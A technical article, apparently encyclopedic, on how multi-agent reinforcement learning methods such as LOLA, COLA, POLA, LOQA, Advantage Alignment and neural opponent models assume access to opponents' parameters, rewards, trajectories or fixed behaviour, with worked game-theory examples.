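# Unrealistic assumptions about opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

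## Learning agents, their opponents, and what each can observe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where the outcome for each depends on what the others do. Researchers have applied it to board games and poker, video games, fleets of warehouse robots, driving in traffic and electronic trading. The other agents are sometimes called "co-players", but researchers tend to call them "opponents" even when all the agents have the same goal. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace this habit to early work on competitive games such as chess.

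Many methods in this field train agents with information that they would rarely have against real opponents. In the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) object to studies that require access to opponents' parameters or records of play "while their problem domain actually gives an incentive to hide information". They also object to studies that assume opponents never change their behaviour, or that agents can see the whole state of the environment. They make these objections in only a few lines and name no specific studies, so the objections are more assertion than finding. Judging them requires some idea of what an agent in a shared environment can ordinarily observe.

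### The partially observable stochastic game

One mathematical model covers most of the field. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by these parts:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, with a probability distribution over the state in which play begins;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ (the list of everyone's choices at one step is the joint action);
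- for each agent i, a set of observations Oᵢ;
- a probability P(s′, o | s, a) that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and gives the agents the joint observation o;
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a).

At each step, all agents act simultaneously, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward and observation. The state is the full description of the environment, and researchers call it the global state to distinguish it from the part that any one agent sees. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into its next action, or into probabilities over actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of observations, actions and rewards during that run. Each agent tries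 to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its rewards averaged over chance. Often a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Because each agent has its own reward function, the model covers teams that share one reward, zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the many games between these extremes. The model is equally flexible about what each agent observes. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two examples: robot footballers that see the entire pitch but have to infer an opposing robot's pass from the way the ball moves, and a market where all participants see the prices but not each other's orders.

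Game theorists usually assume that every player knows the full game, including the other players' rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, Albrecht and colleagues describe the usual convention as one where an agent knows neither how the environment responds to actions nor anyone's reward function, including its own. Taken strictly, this means an agent can learn only from its own observations (which may or may not show what the others did), actions and rewards, and any other information a method uses is privileged.

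### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Agent 1's expected return is U₁(π₁, π₂) when it follows policy π₁ and its opponent follows π₂. A best response to π₂ is any π₁ that maximizes this return. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither agent gains by changing its policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium has both agents choosing uniformly at random, which gives each an expected return of 0.

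Exploitability measures how vulnerable a policy is to an opponent that knows it. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 1/4 per round. The equilibrium value is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 1/4. Wong and colleagues define exploitability as the average score against a worst-case adversary that plays a best response at every turn, and it falls to zero at equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, there may be several equilibria with different values, so researchers have to state which value they measure the opponent's gain from. In large games, researchers cannot compute the exact best response, so they train an opponent instead, and its gain is only a lower bound on what a best response would gain.

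### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example of mixed interests is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs (the agent's first, the opponent's second):

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever its opponent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, though both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

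When a game is repeated, a policy can react to earlier rounds. The best-known reactive policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Over ten rounds that totals 14, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. If play has no fixed end and the discount factor γ is at least 2/3, no policy earns more against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation, and two tit-for-tat agents are in equilibrium at 3 per round. (The threshold is 2/3 because the most profitable deviation alternates between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 and 0 in turn and is worth 5/(1 − γ²), against 3/(1 − γ) for cooperation.) Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. An agent that cooperates unconditionally does worst of all against a best response, because its opponent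 defects and earns 5 every round. The opponent's gain is 2 per round relative to mutual cooperation and 4 relative to mutual defection, so the reference value needs to be stated.

The same payoffs show what goes wrong with the simplest kind of learning. Agents in this field typically improve their own policies without considering how their behaviour will affect what the others learn, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes. Such an agent is a naive learner. It nudges its parameters in whatever direction raises its own return while treating the opponent's policy as a constant. Let two naive learners have no memory, so that each has a single parameter, its probability of cooperating: p for the agent, q for the opponent. The agent's expected payoff is

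3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and its rate of change with p is −(1 + q). That is negative for every q, so each learner cooperates less after every update, and the pair slide from wherever they began to a payoff of 1 each. Neither calculation includes the fact that the other agent is learning as well. Memory alters the result, since a naive learner facing tit-for-tat can discover that cooperation pays, but it will still take that opponent's rule as given.

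When both sides learn, what each has learned also goes out of date. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. One agent drifts towards paper, the other learns to prefer scissors, the first adjusts in turn, and the cycle may continue indefinitely. The environment is non-stationary because each agent's opponents are part of its environment and their policies keep changing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the proofs that single-agent learning converges assume a stationary environment, so they don't apply here.

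A stationary opponent follows a policy that does not change during the interaction, though its actions may vary widely. Tit-for-tat is stationary by this definition because it uses the same rule in every round. Albrecht and Stone warn that researchers distinguish fixed from changing behaviour in different ways, so a method said to handle "adaptive" opponents may handle fewer kinds than the description suggests.

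### Four assumptions

Wong and colleagues' objections concern four assumptions. For each, it matters whether the assumption has to hold during training, when the designers form the policy, or during deployment, when the agent meets opponents its designers do not control.

| Assumption | Needed in training? | Needed at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the opponent's parameters and knows its learning rule | Yes, for methods that calculate the opponent's next update | Only if the agent goes on learning in this way against the opponents it meets |
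| The agent has the opponent's trajectories: what it observed and did | Yes, for methods that fit a predictive model to them | Yes if the finished model takes the opponent's record as input; no if it works from the agent's own observations |
| The agent, or the procedure that trains it, sees the global state | Often, to judge how good each action was | Usually not, since the finished policy acts on local observations |
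| The opponent's behaviour is fixed | Often, because standard learning rules presume it | Yes, if the agent relies on a model or a best response prepared beforehand |

LOLA, a 2018 method that differentiates through the opponent's learning step, is the usual example of the first row. The usual example of the third row is centralised critics, which are networks that use every agent's information to score actions during training.

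Papoudakis and colleagues' 2019 table of 18 methods for coping with non-stationarity gives a rough idea of how common the first two were. Three methods needed the opponents' parameters, eight needed their observations or their observations and actions, and seven needed none of these. Four of the eight were centralised at execution as well as in training, so they still used the opponents' information when acting. The table is old and covers a single problem, so its proportions are weak evidence about the field today. The accompanying judgement has lasted better. Papoudakis and colleagues held that access to opponents' observations and actions is not a strong assumption in centralised training but is "too strong" in testing.

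Simulation makes all four assumptions easy to adopt because the researcher controls every agent. The opponent's parameters sit in the same computer's memory as the learner's. Its observations and actions pass through the program that calculates the rewards, and that program must hold the global state to compute the next one. The researcher can make an opponent stationary by no longer updating it. Reading any of this information takes little effort, and it helps because a learner that can see its opponents' actions can account for the changes they cause. Albrecht and colleagues give simulation as the example of where such centralisation is feasible. The most popular scheme in the field, centralised training with decentralised execution, uses it to let agents learn from joint information and afterwards act on their own observations alone.

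In some applications, the simulator matches real conditions fairly well. For example, the owner of a warehouse with a hundred mobile robots can train them together, log everything they observe and do, and update them all at once. Radio links may fail, but no robot gains by withholding information, and each robot works with the same robots it trained with.

Rival trading firms keep their orders and models private and can change them at any time. A seller in a negotiation has reason to hide the lowest price she would take, because a buyer who knew it would probably offer no more. The defender of a computer network sees only some of an intruder's traffic, and the intruder changes tactics once detected. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an agent repeatedly meets opponents whose learning rules, objectives and update schedules it does not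 know. In the "uninformed" version, the agent does not see their actions either, so it cannot estimate how the environment responds to a joint action.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted that multi-agent systems were still rare and often highly controlled, such as those in automated warehouses, but that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets. They expected deployed agents to meet and adapt to one another far more often, and complained that developers still built and tested them in isolation.

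Whether an assumption is unrealistic depends on the setting, and a single setting can support one of the four assumptions while ruling out another. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on attacking trained agents, considers vehicles from different parties merging onto a motorway. Agents of different parties cannot share information there, and none can quickly obtain the global state. Yet the paper assumes that the other vehicles' policies stay fixed in the short run, because retraining and re-testing a driving system takes years. That is plausible for cars, though it also makes the attacker's task easier. The same assumption would probably be false in a market where a firm can change its trading program overnight.

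*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady et al., 2025) draws a similar conclusion about the field at large. It argues that no method should be expected to work when all its assumptions fail, but that designers should say which assumptions are essential and which can be relaxed. It also separates changes to the conditions of training from changes that a finished policy meets in use. For the four assumptions about opponents, the second kind is usually more serious. A designer who needs privileged information only in training can often get it by building a simulator with stand-in opponents, though these may not resemble the real ones closely. If the agent needs the information at deployment, a real opponent has to supply it, willingly or not. The same is true of an agent that keeps learning after release, even if its method is nominally a training method, because its updates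 then depend on information from unfamiliar opponents.

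## Knowing the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule

The most demanding of the four assumptions is that an agent can read its opponent's parameters and knows how the opponent will update them. An agent with this access can choose its behaviour to influence what the opponent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the idea and a method called LOLA. The method was meant to get self-interested agents to learn to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two naive learners usually end up defecting.

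### Predicting the opponent's next update

Let θ₁ be the agent's parameters and θ₂ the opponent's, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected returns. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the gradient with respect to θ₁, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each number in θ₁ changes. ∇₂ does the same for θ₂. A naive learner repeats the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where the step size δ determines how far the parameters move. LOLA replaces V₁ with the return that the agent would get after the opponent's next update, and derives a new rule in three steps:

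1. If the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, its next update is Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).
2. After that update the agent's return will be V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). When the update is small, this is roughly V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂), which is the present return plus the effect of the opponent's move on the agent.
3. The agent differentiates this sum with respect to its own parameters. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the result has an extra term:

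θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The extra term multiplies the effect of the opponent's parameters on the agent's return by the effect of the agent's parameters on the opponent's update. Computing each effect requires different information about the opponent.

| Part of the extra term | What it measures | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| ∇₂V₁ | How the agent's return changes with the opponent's parameters | The opponent's parameters |
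| ∇₁∇₂V₂ | How the agent's parameters alter the direction of the opponent's update | The opponent's payoffs, as well as its parameters |
| η, and the choice of ∇₂V₂ as the opponent's direction | How far the opponent moves, and by what rule | The opponent's step size and learning rule |

An agent can estimate the ordinary gradient, ∇₁V₁, from its own actions and rewards without seeing θ₂, but it cannot estimate the extra term this way. In a zero-sum game, the agent can get the opponent's payoffs by reversing the sign of its own, but this does not give it the opponent's parameters or learning rule.

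The published rule also takes a shortcut in step 2, where both Δθ₂ and ∇₂V₁ depend on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues differentiated only Δθ₂ and left the other dependence to future work. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) instead differentiates the whole look-ahead return, and reports that this is easier to implement and generally gives better and more consistent results.

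### A worked example

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoffs are the reverse. Let x be the agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, so that x lies between −1 and 1, and let y be the same quantity for the opponent. The expected payoffs are then

V₁ = xy and V₂ = −xy.

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose heads half the time.

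The ordinary gradient of V₁ with respect to x is y. The agent's payoff changes with y at the rate x. The opponent's own gradient is −x, so LOLA predicts that y will move by −ηx, and each unit increase in x lowers the opponent's gradient by 1. The extra term is therefore x × (−1) × η, and the published rule moves x in the direction

y − ηx.

Suppose the opponent is actually fixed at y = 0.2, so it shows heads 60% of the time, but the agent assumes η = 1. The rule raises x when it is below 0.2 and lowers it when it is above 0.2, so x settles at 0.2 and the agent earns 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per round. The best response is to show heads every time, x = 1, which earns 0.2. LOLA loses four fifths of the available payoff because it accounts for a reaction that the opponent never makes. With the full derivative, y − 2ηx, the agent settles at x = 0.1 and earns only 0.02.

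This caution makes sense against an opponent that does learn. If the agent plays x = 1 and the opponent takes the predicted step, y falls from 0.2 to −0.8 and the agent loses 0.8 per round. At x = 0.2, y falls only to 0 and the agent breaks even. The assumed step size matters as much as the assumed rule. With η = 0.2 or less, the agent moves to x = 1 and exploits the frozen opponent fully. Researchers choose η in their experiments and often tune it for good results, but an agent facing an unknown opponent would have to guess it.

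### Results with true parameters and with estimates

For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator −3. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time over 50 training runs and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to permanent defection. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games but still had access to each other's true parameters, the LOLA figures fell to 66% and −1.17. In repeated matching pennies with exact gradients, LOLA pairs reached the equilibrium 99% of the time, and naive pairs never did.

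A LOLA agent got −1.28 per round against a naive learner, which got −1.54. The naive learner still did better than the −1.99 it would have got against another naive learner. An agent is therefore not always harmed when its opponent can read its parameters, although it cannot benefit in matching pennies, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the same kind of access for a related method, in which a planning agent uses rewards and penalties to make other agents cooperate. The planner predicts the players' updates much as LOLA does. Baumann calls its access to their parameters and gradients "a restrictive assumption" and notes that "agents may have an incentive to conceal their inner workings in adversarial settings". To calculate how it can change a player's update, the planner needs to know only the rewards it hands out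 itself, whereas a LOLA agent needs to know its opponent's payoffs, which it does not set.

Baumann's suggested remedy is the one that Foerster and colleagues had already tested, which is to estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour. The agent records the states sₜ in which the opponent acted and the actions uₜ that it took. It then looks for the parameters under which those actions would have been most probable:

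θ̂₂ = the value of θ₂ that maximises Σₜ log π(uₜ | sₜ; θ₂).

The agent replaces θ₂ in the LOLA rule with a maximum-likelihood estimate of the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues kept refitting this estimate to recent data because the opponent kept changing.

They tested this version in the Coin Game, a grid on which a red agent and a blue agent pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. When LOLA agents had each other's true parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had estimates. If indiscriminate collection gives about 50%, the agents with estimates achieved roughly a third of the improvement.

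Those percentages may be unreliable, because Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original Coin Game program, including one that awarded every tie to the red agent, and say that these make the results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA agents cooperated much less and tended to defect even when they had their opponent's true parameters. But Zhao and colleagues also used a different gradient estimator, a different network and shorter games, so this was not an exact replication.

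Even with a perfect estimate of θ₂, which would remove the need to read the opponent's parameters directly, the agent would need a record of the opponent's actions and the states in which it took them. The agent can record both in the Coin Game, where both agents see the whole grid, but in poker the opponent acts on cards that the agent cannot see. The agent also still needs the opponent's reward at every step, which appears in the formula that LOLA uses to estimate ∇₁∇₂V₂ from sampled games, and it still has to assume a learning rule and a step size. Finally, the opponent's policy has to stay fixed while the agent collects data. In these experiments, each agent played thousands of games in parallel and updated its policy only between batches.

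### When both agents look ahead

LOLA's prediction is correct only if the opponent is naive. When two LOLA agents train together, each predicts an update that the other does not make. In the matching pennies example, at x = y = 0.2 and with all step sizes equal to 1, the agent expects y to fall by 0.2. But the opponent's own LOLA rule moves y in the direction −x − ηy, so y falls by 0.4.

One fix is to assume that the opponent uses LOLA too. Foerster and colleagues tested this second-order version against an ordinary LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma. It earned −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, whereas two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other earned −1.04 each. They took this as a sign that agents would not gain from competing to make ever deeper predictions. But the underlying problem remains, because the second-order agent is also wrong about its opponent if that opponent looks ahead equally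 far.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, asked what happens if the agents keep adding levels. If the predicted updates settle down, the limit is consistent: each agent predicts exactly what the other does. But they need not settle down. In one simple two-parameter game with an assumed step size of 1, the predictions roughly double with each level and never converge. COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, avoids the sequence altogether. It looks for two update functions, f₁ and f₂, that satisfy

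f₁ = α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for all parameters, where α is both agents' step size. Each function is a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the two networks to reduce the mismatch between the sides of these equations at randomly chosen values of θ₁ and θ₂. Only then do the agents use the functions to learn the game.

Consistency makes learning more stable. Willi and colleagues proved that, in the game with payoffs xy and −xy, LOLA diverges from any non-zero starting point once the step size exceeds 1. Any linear solution to the consistency equations converges to the equilibrium at any step size. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA learned a noisy policy resembling tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff when the assumed step size was large. When it was small, every method in the comparison learned to defect, so cooperation depended on assuming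 that the opponent makes large updates.

COLA did not fix LOLA's "arrogance", researchers' term for its tendency to try to influence the opponent as if the opponent were not trying to influence it. For example, LOLA can move agents away from stable points where ordinary gradient learning would leave them. Researchers had suspected that LOLA's inconsistent assumptions caused this, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can do the same.

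COLA still assumes access to the opponent's payoff function, parameters and gradients, as Willi and colleagues state. It replaces the assumption that the opponent learns naively with the assumption that the opponent follows the matching half of the same solution to the consistency equations. This is reasonable if one designer trains both agents, but it is hard to justify for an unknown opponent and false if the opponent does not learn. In matching pennies with the opponent's parameter y fixed at 0.2 and α = 1, the linear solution to these equations settles at x = 0.1, where the agent earns 0.02, half of what it earns with LOLA's published rule.

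### One policy, many sets of parameters

Knowing exactly how the opponent behaves is still not enough for LOLA, because programs can store the same policy in different ways. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies stores a number z and plays y = 2z. Its behaviour at any moment is the same as before, but a gradient step on z moves y four times as far as a step on y would, because the factor of 2 enters once when the program calculates the gradient and again when it converts z back to y. The published LOLA rule now moves x in the direction y − 4ηx. Against the frozen opponent, with η = 1, it stops at x = 0.05 instead of 0.2.

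Zhao and colleagues showed that how a policy is parameterized affects what LOLA agents learn as well as how fast they learn it. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, LOLA always found tit-for-tat when each agent stored its five probabilities of cooperating in a simple table. When they applied an invertible change of coordinates to the table, which leaves every policy available, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. With neural networks and payoffs equivalent to the original ones, LOLA agents cooperated 41% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, compared with 100% for the original table.

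POLA (proximal LOLA), an alternative to LOLA, measures change in behaviour instead of parameters. Each agent looks for the new policy with the highest return after a penalty for how much its action probabilities differ from those of the old policy. It assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. Parameters only describe policies in this calculation, so two opponents that behave identically lead to the same update, provided that the best update is unique. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so agents approximate it with many small gradient steps. In the same prisoner's dilemma, POLA agents with neural networks cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, and those with the altered table did so every time.

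POLA therefore suits an agent that has to estimate its opponent's policy, because any network that reproduces the opponent's behaviour will work. LOLA is less sensitive to the choice of opponent model than the theory suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA agents using the simple table for their own policies still learned to reciprocate when they modelled the opponent with a neural network. They failed only when the model used the altered table.

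With estimated opponents, POLA performed about as well as with true parameters in a prisoner's dilemma where agents remembered the whole history, and slightly worse in the Coin Game. But the estimates took 20 million steps of play between one set of updates and the next (200 batches of 2,000 games, each 50 steps long), all against an opponent whose policy did not change. POLA removed the need to know how the opponent stores its policy, but kept most of the other assumptions. The agents knew how the environment responds to actions, which let them simulate further games, and they used the opponent's states and rewards to estimate its expected return.

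### Using the opponent's rewards instead of its parameters

A different group of methods drops the simulated learning step. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, start from the opponent's action values. The action value Q₂(s, b) is the return that the opponent can expect if it takes action b in state s and then continues with its policy. LOQA assumes that the opponent prefers actions with higher values, according to the formula

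π₂(b | s) ≈ exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum covers all of the opponent's possible actions b′.

The agent can influence these values. If it defects more often after the opponent defects, defection becomes worth less to the opponent, which should then defect less. LOQA computes how the agent's parameters affect Q₂, and through Q₂ the opponent's choices, and adds this effect to the ordinary gradient. It needs neither θ₂ nor η. It also takes less compute, because it does not differentiate through an opponent's learning steps. Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA agents for the Coin Game in 2 hours, compared with 8 for POLA.

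LOQA's requirements are easier to overlook than LOLA's. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that their formula uses the opponent's real action-value function, and suggest that a fully decentralised agent could substitute its own estimate, but the agent would need the opponent's rewards to make that estimate. LOQA also assumes that opponents choose actions according to their action values, and Aghajohari and colleagues name its inability to shape opponents that don't as its main limitation. Their agents trained against themselves and their own earlier versions, so they mostly met opponents with a similar design.

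Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the calculation further. The advantage A₁(t) measures how much better the agent's prospects are after the actions at step t than they were on average in that state, and A₂(t) measures the same for the opponent. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely when A₁(t) is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

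A₁(t) + βγ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] A₂(t),

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor, and β reflects how strongly the opponent favours its better actions. Suppose that βγ is 0.5, that the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, and that the present step leaves the opponent 1 better off than expected. The added term is then +1, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that benefits its opponent. If the earlier advantages had added up to −2, the term would be −1. The agent learns to help an opponent when things have gone well for it and to withhold help when they have gone badly, which in the prisoner's dilemma produces something close to tit-for-tat.

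Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's extra term has the same form apart from a scaling factor, and that LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two agents' advantages, under a technical condition on how the opponent's policy is parameterised. They also proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from one. Elsewhere, the method depends on the opponent learning from its own rewards. If the opponent never updates, the term cannot change the opponent's behaviour but still changes what the agent learns.

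To calculate A₂(t), the training program fits a second value estimate to the opponent's rewards. Because of this, Duque and colleagues changed one of their test environments, the Negotiation Game. In the original game, two agents divide a set of items, and each knows only how much it values them itself. Duque and colleagues made the values public because their method would otherwise have had an "unfair edge" over ordinary learners by using the opponent's value function. This made the comparison fair, but it also revealed information that a real negotiator tries to hide. The experiment is good evidence that Advantage Alignment helps agents reach cooperative deals when both sides know what the other wants, but it provides little evidence about negotiations in which they do not.

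Later applications have kept the same access. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary multi-agent training pushed language models towards greedy behaviour in every social dilemma tested, so it used Advantage Alignment, whose update includes the opponent's advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors facing climate risk. Each agent's update used the advantages of all the others, and the companies shared one set of parameters and the investors shared another. The agents produced more total wealth than ordinary learners.

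Shaping may not account for all of that gain. Early in training, value estimates lag behind improving policies, so past advantages tend to look positive. The added term then works much like a direct reward for the other agents' success. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues believe this early bias partly explains why the method finds cooperative outcomes.

Using every agent's rewards is not a problem in a simulated economy, and it does not necessarily prevent the trained policy from being deployed. Aghajohari and colleagues and Duque and colleagues both test fixed policies against opponents that were not part of training, and a fixed policy resembling tit-for-tat needs to observe only its opponent's actions. But a company that kept updating its policy with Advantage Alignment in a real market would need its competitors' rewards at every step, and competitors' published financial accounts would be late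 and incomplete.

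## Seeing the opponent's observations and actions

Most agents that try to anticipate an opponent work from a record of its play rather than from its parameters. They use this record to build a model of the opponent. Albrecht and Stone define such a model as a function that takes part of the interaction so far and predicts something about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its style of play. In fictitious play, the classic example from 1951, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy.

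Neural-network versions replace the counts with four components:

- an input hₜ, which is the information the model may use at step t;
- a target yₜ, which is the fact about the opponent that the model has to predict;
- a loss, often −log p(yₜ | hₜ), which is small when the model gave a high probability to what turned out to be true (with natural logarithms, 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2);
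- a policy π(aₜ | oₜ, zₜ), which chooses the agent's action from its own observation oₜ and the model's output zₜ.

The output zₜ may be the prediction itself or a list of numbers from inside the network, which researchers call an embedding.

A model that takes the opponent's record as input still needs it at deployment. One that uses the record as its target needs it only during training, because a finished model makes predictions without checking them. (LOLA's fitted opponent model, which the agent keeps refitting, needs it throughout.)

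### From DRON to the 2019 survey

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) introduced an early neural opponent model, the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on a simplified two-player football game on a 6 × 9 grid. The opponent followed hand-written rules and chose an offensive or a defensive mode at random for each game. DRON used one network for the state of the game and another for the opponent. The opponent network's input included the opponent's latest move, how often the opponent had made each kind of move, and how often the agent had lost the ball to the opponent.

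He and colleagues combined the two networks in two ways. The simpler version joined their outputs and estimated the value of each action from the result. The other version had several "expert" networks, each with its own estimates, and the opponent network set each expert's weight. The simpler version averaged 0.660 points per game and the other 0.675, compared with 0.616 for an ordinary network that treated the opponent as part of the environment.

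The gain came from games against the offensive mode, where the ordinary network scored 0.811 and the two DRON versions scored 0.875 and 0.870. The DRON scores were close to the 0.897 of a network trained against that mode alone. Against the defensive mode, all of these methods scored between 0.48 and 0.51.

He et al. also trained the opponent network to predict the opponent's next action or its mode. The mode is privileged information, since a real opponent would not announce it. Training the network to predict the mode made little difference, raising the simpler version's average from 0.660 to 0.669 and lowering the other version's from 0.675 to 0.672.

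Both players in this game see the whole pitch, so the agent can calculate all of DRON's inputs for itself. Later designs needed more information. Papoudakis and colleagues' 2019 survey lists three methods from 2018 that, like DRON, used the opponent's information even when acting. In the method by Raileanu and colleagues, the agent runs its own policy network with the roles reversed to infer which goal would have led it to act as the opponent did. This requires the opponent's actions and the situation in which the opponent chose them. The other two methods, by Rabinowitz and colleagues and by Grover and colleagues, compress another agent's past trajectories into an embedding and use it to predict what that agent will do. Papoudakis and colleagues objected to such access in testing and listed models that work without it as an open problem.

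Later work still made this assumption. The method in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (Yu, Jiang and Lu, 2024) takes as input the full history of the environment's states and of every agent's actions. The paper argues that agents should predict where an opponent is heading instead of its next move. An opponent walking from square (0, 0) to square (2, 2) by the shortest route has six possible sequences of steps but only one destination, so the destination is easier to predict. It is also more likely to be shared by opponents that the agent has not met.

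### Albrecht and Stone's audit

Albrecht and Stone recorded the assumptions of each method in their survey. The totals for five families of methods are below. Each entry is one paper or a few closely related papers by the same researchers.

| Family | What the model does | Entries | Assume that states and actions are fully observable | Assume fixed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Learns the opponent's action probabilities from its actions | 29 | 21 | 26 |
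| Type-based reasoning | Decides which of several known behaviours the opponent has | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Plan recognition | Infers the opponent's goal and plan | 30 | 19 | 23 |
| Classification | Assigns a label, such as "aggressive" | 17 | 4 | 15 |
| Recursive reasoning | Simulates the opponent's reasoning about the agent | 21 | 4 | 14 |

Full observability makes it easy to miss that a method relies on the opponent's observations, because they are the same as the agent's own. Type-based reasoning and policy reconstruction assume full observability most often, in over 70% of their entries. Albrecht and Stone noted that most of the exceptions in policy reconstruction concerned games such as poker, and that these methods often needed expert knowledge of how likely each observation was.

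Recursive reasoning looks much better in the table, but to simulate an opponent's thinking, the agent has to know how the opponent perceives the environment, which an unfamiliar opponent would not disclose. Albrecht and Stone also assumed that the agent had some way to recognise actions from raw observations. Their tables end in early 2018, before most of the neural methods described here.

### Using the opponent's record only in training

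Two authors of the 2019 survey soon proposed a solution to the problem it had left open. Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a pair of networks called an autoencoder. An encoder compresses some data into an embedding z, and a decoder reconstructs data from z. Ordinarily the decoder has to reproduce the encoder's own input. Here, the encoder receives the agent's trajectory, τ₁, and the decoder has to reproduce the opponent's, τ₂. Training maximises

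E[log p(τ₂ | z)] − β KL(q(z | τ₁) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is large when the decoder gives high probability to what the opponent did. In the second term, KL measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed standard distribution p(z), and β sets the weight of this penalty. After training, the agent keeps only the encoder, so it no longer needs the opponent's record.

Papoudakis and Albrecht compared this design with one whose encoder received the opponent's own record. They prepared ten opponents for each of four small environments, trained agents with five and kept the other five for testing. Agents given the opponent's record earned more reward against the training opponents in every environment. But they did poorly against new opponents in two communication games because they had overfitted to the training opponents. The two designs used different reinforcement learning algorithms,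 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the record.

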